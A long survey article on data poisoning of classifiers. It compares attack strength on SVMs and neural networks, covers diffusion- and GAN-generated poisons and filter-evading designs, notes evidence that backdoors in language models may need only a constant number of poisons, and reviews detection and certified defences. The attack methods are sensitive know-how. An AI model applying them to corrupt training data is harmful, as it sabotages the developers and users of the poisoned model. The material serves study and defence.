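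A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* describes an attack that steers this process. At each step, the attacker estimates the finished image and computes two losses on it. The first measures whether a classifier assigns the image to its labelled class. The second, which has a much smaller weight, measures how closely the gradient from training on the image would match the gradient the attacker wants. Differentiating the second loss with respect to the pixels involves the mixed second derivative, so the guidance reflects how a poison affects training.

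The resulting images are starting points for an existing poisoning attack, which refines them while limiting pixel changes to a small amount. The attacker then keeps the images that score best.

The measurements cover attacks on single images and attacks that use hidden triggers. On CIFAR-10, 50 poisons among 50,000 training images made a network trained from scratch misclassify a chosen image in 70% of trials. Witches' Brew, the strongest earlier attack in the comparison, reached 20%. With 25 poisons, the rates were 30% and zero. A targeted attacker wants to preserve overall accuracy, and the poisoned networks still classified about 92% of clean validation images correctly. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how well diffusion could lower overall accuracy.

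This generator makes the attack more potent but slower. The attacker has to train a diffusion model on most or all of the victim's data, run the guided process for each image, and discard many of the results. The researchers list these requirements as a limitation.

*Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) reports an experiment that comes closer to lowering accuracy in general. A diffusion model trained on MNIST images already altered to fool a classifier produced new images that also fooled it. As the share of altered images in the diffusion model's training data rose, the classifier's accuracy on the generated images fell roughly in proportion. But the classifier never trained on the generated images, so this drop measures evasion rather than damage from poisoning.

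Researchers have also used generative adversarial networks against other kinds of target. Zhao and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which synthetic images degraded a model that several participants trained jointly, and work from 2024 in which false interaction records changed the rankings of a cloud-service recommender.

In *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026), the attacker publishes the generator. A victim downloads what appears to be a good diffusion model and uses it to create extra training images. The model produces subtly harmful images of particular classes at a rate the attacker set in advance, and these images poison the victim's classifier. The attacker has no more work to do after training the diffusion model, however many poisons the victim generates with it.

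## Are neural networks harder to poison than support vector machines?

In 2012, a single poisoned training example lowered the accuracy of a support vector machine (SVM) by more than ten percentage points, while a thousand have often lowered a neural network's by only one or two. This suggests that networks are harder to poison, but "harder" could mean that harmful examples take more computation to find, that the best known attack does less damage, or that no attack could do as much.

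Neural networks take more computation to poison than support vector machines. The 2012 attack on support vector machines solves a small linear system, whereas back-gradient optimisation took three months against a small convolutional network. The gap has narrowed because gradient cancelling doesn't simulate training. Lu and colleagues ran it for 1,000 epochs on every model, from logistic regression to a ResNet-34, so a larger network made each step slower but did not need more steps.

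Poisoning has damaged neural networks less than linear models on MNIST, though the difference is smaller than the best-known results suggest. Nobody has shown that neural networks are necessarily harder to damage.

### Why the headline results don't compare

| Attack | Target model | Clean training examples | Classes | Poisons | Accuracy damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM gradient attack, 2012 | Linear SVM | 100 | 2 | 1 added | 10–18, best of five restarts |
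| Direct gradient method, 2017 | Small network, already trained | None in the poisoned step | 10 | 1 | 88 |
| Back-gradient optimisation, 2017 | Convolutional network | 1,000 | 3 | 10 added | Not significant |
| TGDA, 2022 | Convolutional network | 42,000 | 10 | 1,260 added | 1.1 |
| Metagradient attack, 2025 | ResNet-9 | 39,000 | 10 | 1,000 replaced | 14 |

Someone could use this table to argue either side. The 88 points come from a single update, so they aren't evidence about retraining. The SVM had 100 training images, so its one poison made up the same share of the training data as 420 poisons would among 42,000.

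The number of classes also affects how much accuracy an attack removes. Random guessing is right 50% of the time with two classes and 10% with ten, so an attacker who reduces a 98% accurate classifier to guessing lowers its accuracy by 48 percentage points with two classes and 88 with ten.

These differences appear throughout the literature. Lu and colleagues listed eight earlier attacks that degrade accuracy, with experiments on training sets of 100 to 60,000 examples. Researchers had tested only one of the eight, back-gradient optimisation, on a neural network.

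### Larger training sets are harder to poison

To isolate the effect of training set size, Lu and colleagues ran the 2012 SVM attack and back-gradient optimisation on the digits 1 and 7, varying the number of training images while keeping the budget at 3%. Both attacks became less effective as the training set grew, even though the number of poisons grew with it. The slowness of these attacks is also less apparent on a small training set, because the same percentage budget means fewer poisons to craft.

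In the toy model that averages its data, the size of the training set makes no difference when the poisoned share is fixed, since 3 poisons among 97 clean numbers pull the average exactly as far as 30 among 970. Size probably matters for digit images because each has 784 pixels. A hundred clean images can constrain the weights of a linear classifier in at most a hundred directions, and in the others only the SVM's penalty on large weights limits the poison's effect. With ten thousand images, the clean data constrain the weights in almost every direction that matters. The attack itself may also get worse at larger sizes, because it optimises poisons one by one and cannot coordinate a thousand of them.

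Neural networks appear harder to poison than SVMs partly because their training sets were larger. The pGAN attack also weakened as its training sets grew.

### Comparisons under matched conditions

The fairest evidence comes from experiments that attack several models with the same data and budget, but most of these use logistic regression as the linear model instead of an SVM. Although both have convex losses that penalise mistakes in similar ways, this leaves a gap in the evidence about SVMs.

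When back-gradient optimisation was used to poison spam and ransomware data, a tiny neural network was at best slightly more robust than the linear models. In the TGDA benchmark on full MNIST, logistic regression lost about two and a half times as much accuracy as the convolutional network.

The gap between SVMs and neural networks is much larger when the poisoned data has wrong labels. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* reports results for a linear SVM trained on 8,000 MNIST images of all ten digits. Randomly changing 5% of the labels lowered its accuracy from 84.0% to 81.3%, and changing 20% lowered it to 79.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, changing 5% lowered accuracy by 5.2 points. By contrast, Lu and colleagues added as many label-flipped images as clean ones, and their two MNIST networks lost only 0.10 and 0.07 points.

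(The flipping rule, as printed, changes a label $y$ to $10 - y$. That leaves every 5 correctly labelled and gives every 0 a label that doesn't exist, so the real number of wrong labels may be lower than the budget implies.)

Random forests also show this resistance. In the experiments that tested the linear SVM, a random forest never lost more than 0.75 points on either data set. A flexible model can memorise a mislabelled image as an exception without changing its other predictions, whereas a linear classifier has to shift its whole boundary. A network is therefore much harder to damage than a linear SVM if the attacker can only supply wrong labels, but this conclusion doesn't extend to attackers who can also optimise the inputs.

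One recent result is evidence against the view that networks are robust. The 200 poisons in *Let the Neurons Die* lowered a small network's accuracy by about 9 points in most runs, more than TGDA did with nine times the budget. Those runs were short, so they are better evidence about early training than about fully trained networks. The drop is roughly what would result if the network stopped recognising one of the ten digits, which may be what happened.

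### The gradient that poisons must cancel

Experiments can't show whether a better attack exists. Lu and colleagues instead picked a set of bad weights $w$ and asked how many poisons it takes to make training stop there. They call weights *poisoning reachable* if some set of poisons can make training stop at them.

As in gradient cancelling, the poisons' gradient must cancel that of the clean data. With $g$ for the average gradient of the clean examples at $w$, $g_p$ for that of the poisons, and $\varepsilon$ for the budget as a share of the clean set, this means

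$$g + \varepsilon\, g_p = 0.$$

This is a condition on every weight at once. Taking the inner product with $w$ reduces it to a single equation,

$$s + \varepsilon\,\langle w, g_p\rangle = 0, \qquad s = \langle w, g\rangle.$$

The number $s$ is the rate at which the clean loss rises as all the weights grow by the same factor. It tends to be positive for weights that make confident mistakes, because larger weights make those mistakes more confident. When $s$ is positive, the poisons have to contribute a negative inner product of the same size.

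For a linear classifier with bad weights $w$, the inner product of a poison's gradient with $w$ depends only on the poison's score $t = y\,w^\top x$, which is positive if the bad weights agree with the poison's label. If the loss is $\ell(t)$, the gradient is $\ell'(t)\,y\,x$ and the inner product is $t\,\ell'(t)$.

With the logistic loss, $\ell(t) = \log(1+e^{-t})$, this is

$$t\,\ell'(t) = -\frac{t}{1+e^{t}},$$

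which is lowest at $t \approx 1.28$, where it equals about $-0.28$. However the attacker chooses the poisons, their average can't go below that. The budget must therefore satisfy

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{s}{0.28}.$$

With the hinge loss of an SVM, $\ell(t) = \max(0, 1-t)$, the slope is $-1$ below $t = 1$ and zero above it. The product $t\,\ell'(t)$ falls to $-1$ as the poison approaches the margin, so the minimum budget is simply

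$$\varepsilon \ge s.$$

In both cases the best poison is one that the bad weights classify correctly, because a misclassified poison would push training away from those weights.

Suppose $s = 0.014$. Poisoning logistic regression then takes a budget of at least $0.014/0.28 = 5\%$, or 50 poisons per 1,000 clean examples, and poisoning the SVM takes at least 1.4%, or 14 poisons. If the attacker may use any input, these budgets are also enough. For the hinge loss, the attacker can put every poison at $g/s \approx 71g$ with a positive label. Each poison then lies on the margin and contributes $-71g$, and at a budget of 1.4% the contributions add up to $-g$.

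An SVM normally has a penalty on large weights as well, which also pulls training away from $w$. With the penalty $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$, the price $C$ on violations and $n$ clean examples, the same calculation gives

$$\varepsilon \ge s + \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{nC}.$$

The extra term shrinks as $n$ grows, so if $s$ stays the same, a larger training set makes a given set of bad weights slightly easier to reach. The threshold therefore doesn't explain why the SVM attacks weakened.

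Some models have no minimum budget. With squared-error loss, a poison's gradient can be arbitrarily large in either direction, so one sufficiently extreme example can produce any weights. The toy averaging model behaves this way.

### Why the SVM's lower threshold doesn't make it easier to poison

$s$ depends on the loss, so we can't conclude that an SVM is 3.6 times easier to poison than logistic regression.

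Suppose a linear classifier gives every clean point a score of size 2, with some share of the points on the wrong side. A correctly classified point contributes $-0.24$ to $s$ under the logistic loss and nothing under the hinge loss. A misclassified point contributes 1.76 and 2. The minimum budgets, leaving out the penalty, are:

| Clean points misclassified | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
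| 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 58% | 40% |
| 40% | 202% | 80% |

The same weights can be easier to reach with one loss or the other. In the first row, $s$ is negative for logistic regression, and any budget above zero is enough.

A second problem is that the threshold applies to one particular set of weights, not to a level of accuracy. Lu and colleagues give an example with three clean points on a line, positive at $1$ and $-1$ and negative at $0$. Logistic regression trained on them classifies every point as positive. To make training stop at weights twice as large, the attacker needs a budget of at least 67%, even though doubling the weights changes no predictions.

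An attacker who cares only about accuracy should thus aim for small weights that give low-confidence predictions. For any linear classifier, the threshold approaches zero as the weights do. Halving the target weights for logistic regression on MNIST lowered the threshold from 115% to 54%, and a real attack with a budget of 3% did 44 points of damage instead of 23.

However, very small budgets require enormous poisons, with sizes roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, and real pixel values are bounded. With either loss, a poison's gradient is never longer than its input, and an MNIST image with pixels between 0 and 1 has a length of at most 28. The budget must then be at least $\lVert g\rVert/28$, and shrinking the weights does not remove that limit.

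Reachability gives a strict minimum budget for each set of bad weights, but the attacker is free to choose another set, so reachability doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy for a linear model.

### What changes for a network

The same argument applies to a network's last layer, which is a linear classifier on features that the earlier layers compute. Reaching the threshold is still necessary but no longer sufficient, because the poisons must also cancel the clean gradient in every earlier layer. They can do so only through the features that the network produces from their pixels.

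Another difference is that an SVM's training loss is convex, so weights where the total gradient vanishes are the best fit to the poisoned data, and the developer's training will find them. A network's loss is not convex, so its training may end at a different stationary point from the one the attacker chose.

For both reasons, a particular set of bad weights is harder to reach in a network than in a support vector machine. But networks may not be harder to damage overall, because an attacker also has far more sets of bad weights to aim for.

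The guaranteed minimum also depends on the number of classes. With ten classes, the constant rises from 0.28 to about 1.1, which makes the minimum four times smaller than with two classes. With the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, it is eleven times smaller. Lu and colleagues still quote the two-class threshold for all their models because it predicted their results better, though it is not a proven limit for ten classes.

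They first tested the theory on 200 artificial points in two dimensions, which logistic regression classified perfectly. They chose target weights that misclassified every point. Gradient cancelling reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% when the budget reached the threshold, but failed to do so below it. In ten dimensions, and on real images of 1s and 7s, the attack tended to need somewhat more than the threshold, probably because the optimisation was harder.

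The threshold can also help predict which single images are hard to attack. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from a clean network and find the smallest single step that makes it misclassify a chosen image. They then base their prediction on the minimum budget for the resulting weights. With a budget of 1%, an existing attack succeeded in 79% of trials on CIFAR-10 images of planes. Changing one prediction takes only a small change to the weights, which is one reason networks can look fragile in studies of single-input attacks and robust in the other studies discussed here.

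### Gradient cancelling by model and budget

When Lu and colleagues altered trained models to get target weights for gradient cancelling, they limited the size of the change, so their results show how close bad weights lie to the trained ones. Changing the convolutional network's weights by half their size lowered its accuracy by 25 points, and changing them by their full size lowered it by 86. TGDA's poisons had moved the same network's weights by 74% of their size but lowered its accuracy by only 1.1 points.

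A network's resistance to poisoning therefore doesn't come from a lack of harmful weights nearby. The difficulty is steering training towards them.

The table shows the damage built into the target weights, the two-class threshold, and the damage after retraining on the poisoned data. In all cases, the poisons could have pixel values outside the normal range.

| Target model | Damage at the target weights | Threshold | Budget 3% | Budget 10% | Budget 100% |
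|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.9 | 115% | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.0 | 248% | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.8 | 98% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 129% | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.8 | 108% | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

With a budget of 3%, poisoning did 32% of the intended damage to logistic regression, 30% to the three-layer MNIST network and 39% to the convolutional one, so by this measure the linear model is not the easiest to poison. In absolute terms, logistic regression was two to four times as vulnerable as the networks, but its target model was also far worse. The researchers allowed its weights to change twice as much, relative to their size, because smaller changes did too little damage to be useful.

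I don't think that measure settles the question either, since a more ambitious target for a network would also have a higher threshold.

The choice of target weights matters more than the method of crafting poisons. When the researchers aimed gradient cancelling at weights that TGDA had produced with a 100% budget, it did 2.7, 1.4 and 1.0 points of damage on the three MNIST models with a 3% budget, slightly less than TGDA had done with the same 3%.

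Poisoning budgets far below the threshold still substantially reduced accuracy. Logistic regression lost 23 points with a 3% budget, even though the attack could not reach its target weights with a budget below about 29%. Training instead ended at other weights that also performed badly.

Keeping pixels within the range of the clean images lowered every figure but left the order of the models on MNIST unchanged. With this limit and a budget of 100%, logistic regression lost 29.0 points, the convolutional network 13.3 and the three-layer network 6.5. Letting the attacker replace clean examples instead of adding to them made almost no difference. At a budget of 3%, the convolutional network lost 9.62 points instead of 9.55.

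The data set matters at least as much as the type of model. With 3% poisoning, the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lost more accuracy than either MNIST network, and Lu and colleagues had suggested after their TGDA experiments that MNIST may be harder to poison. Neither benchmark includes a linear model on CIFAR-10, so linear models and networks can be compared only on handwritten digits.

### Treating a very wide network as an SVM

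Since 2024, researchers have used the mathematics of SVMs to prove limits on poisoning for an idealised kind of network. They connect the two through the *neural tangent kernel*. Its value for two inputs is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights at those inputs, averaged over random starting weights. If the hidden layers are infinitely wide, this kernel determines how the network trains. A network trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on its last layer then makes the same predictions as an SVM with that kernel and no bias.

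In this limit the network is an SVM, so it no longer makes sense to ask which is harder to poison. How hard the network is to poison depends on the kernel.

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, used the link to compute certificates, which are proofs that no attack within stated limits can change the prediction on a particular test input. The researchers look for the poisoned data that would push the SVM's score for that input furthest towards the wrong side. They replace the inner training problem with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which the 2012 attack also differentiates. Two yes-or-no variables per training example indicate whether its dual variable is at 0 or at $C$, and a standard solver can then find the worst score. If even that score stays on the right side, the prediction is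 certified.

The guarantees assume that the attacker can change inputs only by a limited amount and cannot change labels or add examples. The solver's computation grows quickly with the number of labelled examples, so the two-class experiments on real data, drawn from networks of linked documents, used ten per class. The method gave useful guarantees even when the attacker could slightly alter all twenty. It replaces the exact kernel values with upper and lower bounds, so a failed certificate does not prove that an attack exists.

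*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) extended the approach to label flips, for which it gives an exact answer without needing such bounds. It was still practical for only a few hundred training examples.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, scaled it up by making $C$ very small. If $C$ is small enough, no training point can reach the margin, whatever the labels. Every point is then an error support vector with a dual variable of exactly $C$, and the prediction is the sign of

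$$\sum_i y_i\,K(x_i, x).$$

This is a weighted vote among the training examples, with no inner problem left to solve. The best attack is to flip the labels that contribute most to the winning side. If six examples contribute 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and $-2$, the total is 9. Flipping the first label lowers it to 3, and then flipping the second lowers it to $-3$. Changing the prediction therefore takes two flips.

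On CIFAR-10, some correct predictions remained provably safe against 1,000 flipped labels, 2% of the training set. An earlier method, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote, could not certify any test image against more than 500 flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combined the two approaches, using a regression loss. With ten models, the combined method certified half of the correctly classified test images against at least 219 flips, compared with 173 for a vote among a thousand models.

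These guarantees limit how much an attack can reduce accuracy. If 60% of test images are classified correctly and certified against 1,000 flips, no attack with 1,000 flips can push accuracy below 60%. The true worst case is usually milder, because each certificate covers flips chosen for that one image, while a real attack must use the same flips for all images.

But the certified model differs greatly from an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, its inputs were features that another network had extracted without using labels, and its single hidden layer was linear, so it was in effect a linear classifier on frozen features. Unlike an ordinary network, an infinitely wide network of this kind also learns no new features during training. For a finite network, the difference from the SVM shrinks in proportion to $\ln h/\sqrt{h}$, where $h$ is the width of the narrowest layer. Widening that layer from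 a thousand units to a million reduces that quantity only about sixteenfold.

### Share or number in large models?

A larger training set dilutes a fixed number of poisoned examples. This protects the largest models only if the damage depends on the share of the data that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the accuracy-degrading case for language models. They trained models with different shares of corrupted text and compared each with a clean model of the same size and training length. Their measure was perplexity on clean text, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between. The relative increase in perplexity, $\Delta$, followed a power law in the share of poison,

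$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

with an exponent $a$ that was not a whole number.

That is odd, because ordinary smooth models should give $a = 2$. In the averaging model, a share $\varepsilon$ of poisons moves the weight in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and the clean error rises with the square of that movement, so halving the share should cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues proved that the same holds for any model with a smooth loss and a well-defined minimum.

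They attribute the exception to rare but influential examples. In a simplified regression model that limits the influence of extreme examples, a higher limit preserves more of the useful rare data but also lets in more of the poison. At the best compromise, the damage scales as a fractional power of the share of poison, and the exponent depends on how much data there is per parameter. For example, when the tail of the data has $q = 3$, the exponent is 0.6 if the ratio of parameters to data stays fixed and 1.33 if data are plentiful. Cutting the share of poison to a tenth of its original value would reduce the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and about 21 in the second. It is a hypothesis that this explanation also applies to real language models.

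The damage to the language models depended on more than the share, because the fitted law changed during training and both $C$ and $a$ rose with model size. A higher $C$ means more damage at large shares, but a higher $a$ means the damage falls faster as the share shrinks, so larger models aren't necessarily more fragile at the small shares a real attacker could manage. The corruption was also random, so an attacker who optimised the text might do more harm.

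By contrast, Souly and colleagues argued in 2025, according to Halder and colleagues, that planting a hidden trigger in a language model may take a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, however large the training set. If the same were true of attacks that degrade accuracy, a larger training set would offer no protection against them.

There is good reason to expect that the number of poisons needed to plant a backdoor doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. In a linear classifier, for example, one input feature might be zero in every clean example and 1 when a trigger is present. The clean data don't affect that feature's weight, so a handful of poisons can set it, whether there are a thousand clean examples or a billion. Lowering accuracy in general is different because it means changing predictions on ordinary inputs, which every clean example counteracts. If producing the bad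 weights takes poisons equal to 5% of the clean data, the attacker needs 50 poisons for a thousand clean examples and 50,000 for a million.

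## Can poisoned examples be detected?

Crude poisons, such as a 5 labelled as a 6, are easy to detect because a trained network has a large loss on them. Poisons designed to pass a filter are much harder to find. Some training methods limit the harm without finding the poisons, but on photographs they greatly reduce accuracy and their guarantees cover very few poisons.

### Watching the loss

Yang and colleagues proposed a detector along with their two attacks, for a network that keeps learning from incoming data. A developer could simply test the network's accuracy at regular intervals, but each test means running the whole validation set. Training already computes the loss on every incoming example, so watching that loss costs almost nothing. The check has three steps:

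1. Record a warning whenever the loss on an incoming example exceeds a threshold.
2. When the number of warnings exceeds a second threshold, measure accuracy on the validation data.
3. If the accuracy is abnormal, raise an alarm. Otherwise, set the count back to zero.

The cross-entropy loss of an example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the example's label. A clean 5 with $p = 0.99$ has a loss of 0.01. The same image labelled 6, with $p = 0.001$, has a loss of 6.9. In the single-update setting, an attacker can't easily avoid a high loss, because an example with a very low loss usually produces a very small training step.

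On MNIST, Yang and colleagues compared the losses for normal and poisoned inputs. The smallest poisoned loss was clearly above the largest normal one, even when the inputs were random noise. Any threshold in that gap would have separated this sample perfectly, but they gave no threshold, detection rate or false-alarm rate. They plotted the loss "incurred by retraining" on each input, which may differ from the loss that the printed algorithm checks.

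The test left out naturally hard examples. The CIFAR-10 network in the same paper misclassified about 29% of correctly labelled test photographs. With cross-entropy, each of those has a loss of at least $\ln 2$ (0.69), and some will have a much higher loss. Honest labelling mistakes are a bigger problem, because a 5 mislabelled as a 6 has exactly the same loss as the attacker's starting image. The accuracy test in step 2 has to distinguish the two. If 2% of honest labels were wrong and the developer allowed 100 warnings before running that test, it would run about once every 5,000 examples even without an attack.

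The check would probably catch the 2017 attacks, but only after they had damaged the network. One poisoned example would trigger one warning, but the poisoned MNIST network had an average loss above 12 on clean images, so the next clean examples would quickly trigger the remaining warnings. The developer would need a saved copy of the earlier weights to undo the damage.

Yang and colleagues did not test poisons made to have a low loss, or retraining from scratch, where every example has a high loss at first. A developer could score the data with a network trained earlier on trusted examples, but a network that has already trained on the poisons may have memorised them, which lowers their loss.

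### Removing outliers before training

Data sanitisation scores every example by how unusual it is, discards the most unusual ones and trains the model on the rest. The reasoning, as given in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), is that poisons resembling clean data should have little effect on the model, so an attacker has to make them different. One of the paper's five filters, similar to the 2017 loss check, discards examples that a model trained on the full data set fits badly.

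Steinhardt and colleagues studied two simpler filters for two-class problems. Write $\mu_y$ for the average input with label $y$. The "sphere" filter keeps an example only if it lies close enough to the average of its class, and the "slab" filter measures distance only along the line between the two averages:

$$\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert \le r_y, \qquad \big|\langle x-\mu_y,\;\mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle\big| \le s_y.$$

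They set the thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, which is strict.

The certified bound limits an SVM's test loss after any attack that passes the filter. The total training loss is at least as large as the loss on the clean examples, because the loss on the poisoned examples can't be negative. On a large data set the clean training loss is close to the test loss, so a limit on the total training loss approximately limits the test loss. With the hinge loss, the bound also limits the error rate, because each misclassified example has a loss of at least 1.

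Steinhardt and colleagues tested the filter first with the true class averages, which a real developer would not know, and then with averages estimated from the poisoned data. Dogfish is the set of dog and fish photographs from the influence-function attack, and IMDB is the set of film reviews. The number of poisoned examples is given as a share of the clean data.

| Data set | Class averages | Poisons added | Error before attack | Highest error found | Certified limit |
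|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | True | 30% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Dogfish | True | 30% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| IMDB | True | 3% | 12% | 23% | Far above the attack |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 40% | None given |
| Dogfish | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 22% | None given |

(The 4% is the highest error on either image data set.)

The film reviews were vulnerable even when the filter used the true averages. Each review is encoded using a vocabulary of 89,527 words, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, so an attacker has many ways to construct poisoned examples that pass the filter.

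On the image data sets, the attack succeeded by moving the class averages themselves. If two classes are equally large and the attacker puts all the poisoned examples in one, a budget of 30% makes up 37.5% of that class, enough to move its average a long way, while a budget of 5% makes up only 9%. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image data sets with budgets up to 5%.

The calculation requires the clean data, so it suits a developer choosing a defence on known data sets, not one who has just received suspicious data. It also doesn't cover neural networks, whose loss is non-convex. An attacker might steer their training into a bad local minimum, which the bound doesn't allow for.

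*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* later showed that other attacks designed to evade filters can get past them. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls outlier removal brittle, partly because inputs with similar representations can have very different training gradients.

*Witches' Brew* (2020) reports a direct measurement for neural networks, from a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4%, or about 2,000 poisons. An outlier filter that discarded 500 images removed 248 poisons and 252 clean images on average, while random choice would have removed 200 poisons. Roughly seven-eighths of the poisons remained. These poisons were meant to change single predictions, so the result may not apply to poisons that have to do more general harm.

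### Do generators make detection harder?

The generator in pGAN balances the damage its poisons do against their likeness to real examples. Experiments with pGAN support a narrower claim than that of Zhao and colleagues, who write that generative methods can produce poisons "indistinguishable from legitimate data".

Muñoz-González and colleagues gave the developer 500 trusted images of each class. Their filter compared each training image with 20 of the trusted images from its labelled class and scored the image by its distance to the nearest five. They set the filter to reject either 5% or 10% of genuine images. They chose it because it had already worked against the SVM gradient attack and back-gradient optimisation, neither of which tries to avoid detection.

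On MNIST, the filter rejected a smaller share of the poisons than of the genuine images whenever likeness had a weight of 0.1 or more in the generator's objective. Real handwriting includes odd-looking digits, which the generator avoided. The filter also missed most poisons when likeness had no weight. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that this was because a 3 labelled as a 5 is still close to real 5s when measured pixel by pixel.

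A weight of 0.1 produced the 12% error rate on MNIST. Raising it further made the poisons more like genuine images but reduced the damage. The extra likeness didn't help the attacker here, because the poisons at 0.1 already passed the filter more often than genuine images did. It might help against a better detector.

The poisons could be distinguished from real data to some extent. Muñoz-González and colleagues expected pGAN's discriminator to do better than chance throughout, because the generator is trained to do damage as well as to produce realistic data. But the discriminator trains on labelled examples of the poisons, which a developer normally doesn't have.

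These poisons are hard to detect because of a constraint in the attack's objective, and a direct method can include the same kind of constraint. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, adding one to a bilevel attack makes an already slow computation slower. A generator can impose the constraint with less computation. Muñoz-González and colleagues did not run a constrained direct attack against the same filter, so it is unknown whether that attack or the generator would do more damage.

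### Splitting the data among many models

A developer can also limit what each poisoned example can affect. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into $k$ parts and train a separate network on each. Each network votes for a class for a new input, and the class with the most votes is the prediction. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only that example's contents (for images, the sum of the pixel values), so adding or removing one example changes only one part and at most one vote.

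Suppose 50 networks classify a photograph, and 32 vote "cat", 12 "dog" and 6 something else. Each poison can at worst turn one cat vote into a dog vote. After nine poisons, cat still leads by 23 to 21. In general, if the winning class $c$ has $n_c$ votes, the prediction is safe against

$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}_{c'<c}\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions or removals. The last term, which is 1 or 0, accounts for ties, which go to the class with the lower number. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another.

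The guarantee holds for any attack, including one that hasn't been invented, and for any repeatable way of training the networks. To make training repeatable, the developer has to fix the order of the data and every random choice.

The cost is that each network learns from very little data:

| Data set | Networks | Average accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes at which half the test images are still certified |
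|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |

(An image counts as certified only if the vote also classifies it correctly.)

On MNIST, the guarantee covers up to 0.85% of the training set, and accuracy falls by a few points. On CIFAR-10, it covers nine poisons, or 0.018% of the training set, while attack experiments commonly use 3%, or 1,500 poisons. The accuracy of 70% is also far below the 95% that a ResNet-18 reaches on the full data, though Levine and Feizi used an older type of network. Using more networks doesn't help on CIFAR-10, because each network becomes too inaccurate for their votes to agree.

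*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least $n$ clean examples to classify an input correctly, a training set of $N$ examples can withstand only about $N/n$ poisoned examples. If that is right, partitioning the training set and using the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Photographs are harder to learn than digits, so $n$ is larger for photographs and the guarantee covers fewer poisoned examples.

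### Getting more out of the votes

Later work has improved the guarantees without changing that picture. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each example to several networks in a fixed pattern. *Run-Off Election* (2023), by Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, adds a second round in which every network chooses between the two leading classes. In the example above, the six networks that voted for neither cat nor dog then pick one. If five of them pick cat, its lead grows from 20 votes to 24. The guarantee has to cover attacks on both rounds, so it doesn't always grow as much as the lead.

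Rezaei and colleagues also trained 32 networks on each of 50 parts of CIFAR-10, 1,600 in total, and averaged the outputs within each part. Their method correctly classified and certified 61.5% of test images against up to 10 poisons, compared with 50.3% for Finite Aggregation using the same number of networks. Against up to 20 poisons, the figures were 47.6% and 19.9%.

Like the kernel-based certificates, all of these treat each test image separately, although a real attacker must use the same set of poisons for every image. Suppose changing one image's prediction requires corrupting the first network, and changing another's requires corrupting the second. An attacker with one poison can change either prediction but not both, yet separate certificates would count both as vulnerable.

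Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* by searching for the set of corrupted networks that changes the most predictions at once. The exact search takes too long on CIFAR-10, so they split the test images into small groups and added up the worst case for each group. The resulting guarantee is valid but slightly lower than the exact search would give. With 50 networks and 10 added poisons, the guaranteed accuracy rose from 47.1% to 51.1%. No set of 10 added poisons can push accuracy on those test images below 51.1%, so this is the relevant figure for attacks that aim to lower accuracy.

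Certificates cover many more poisoned examples if the attacker can change only labels. The developer can then trust the images, so every network can use features learned from the full set of images without their labels. With 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified the predictions for half the test images against 392 flipped labels, with a clean accuracy of 89.0%.

The ordinary vote certificate assumes that a single flip can change any network's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead use the kernel-based certificates for very wide networks to calculate how many flips it takes to change each model's vote. On MNIST, the median guarantee among correctly classified images was 356 flips with 12 models but 82 with 1,200, because splitting the data so finely lost robustness that the individual models already had.

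### Bounding the weights, and recent extensions

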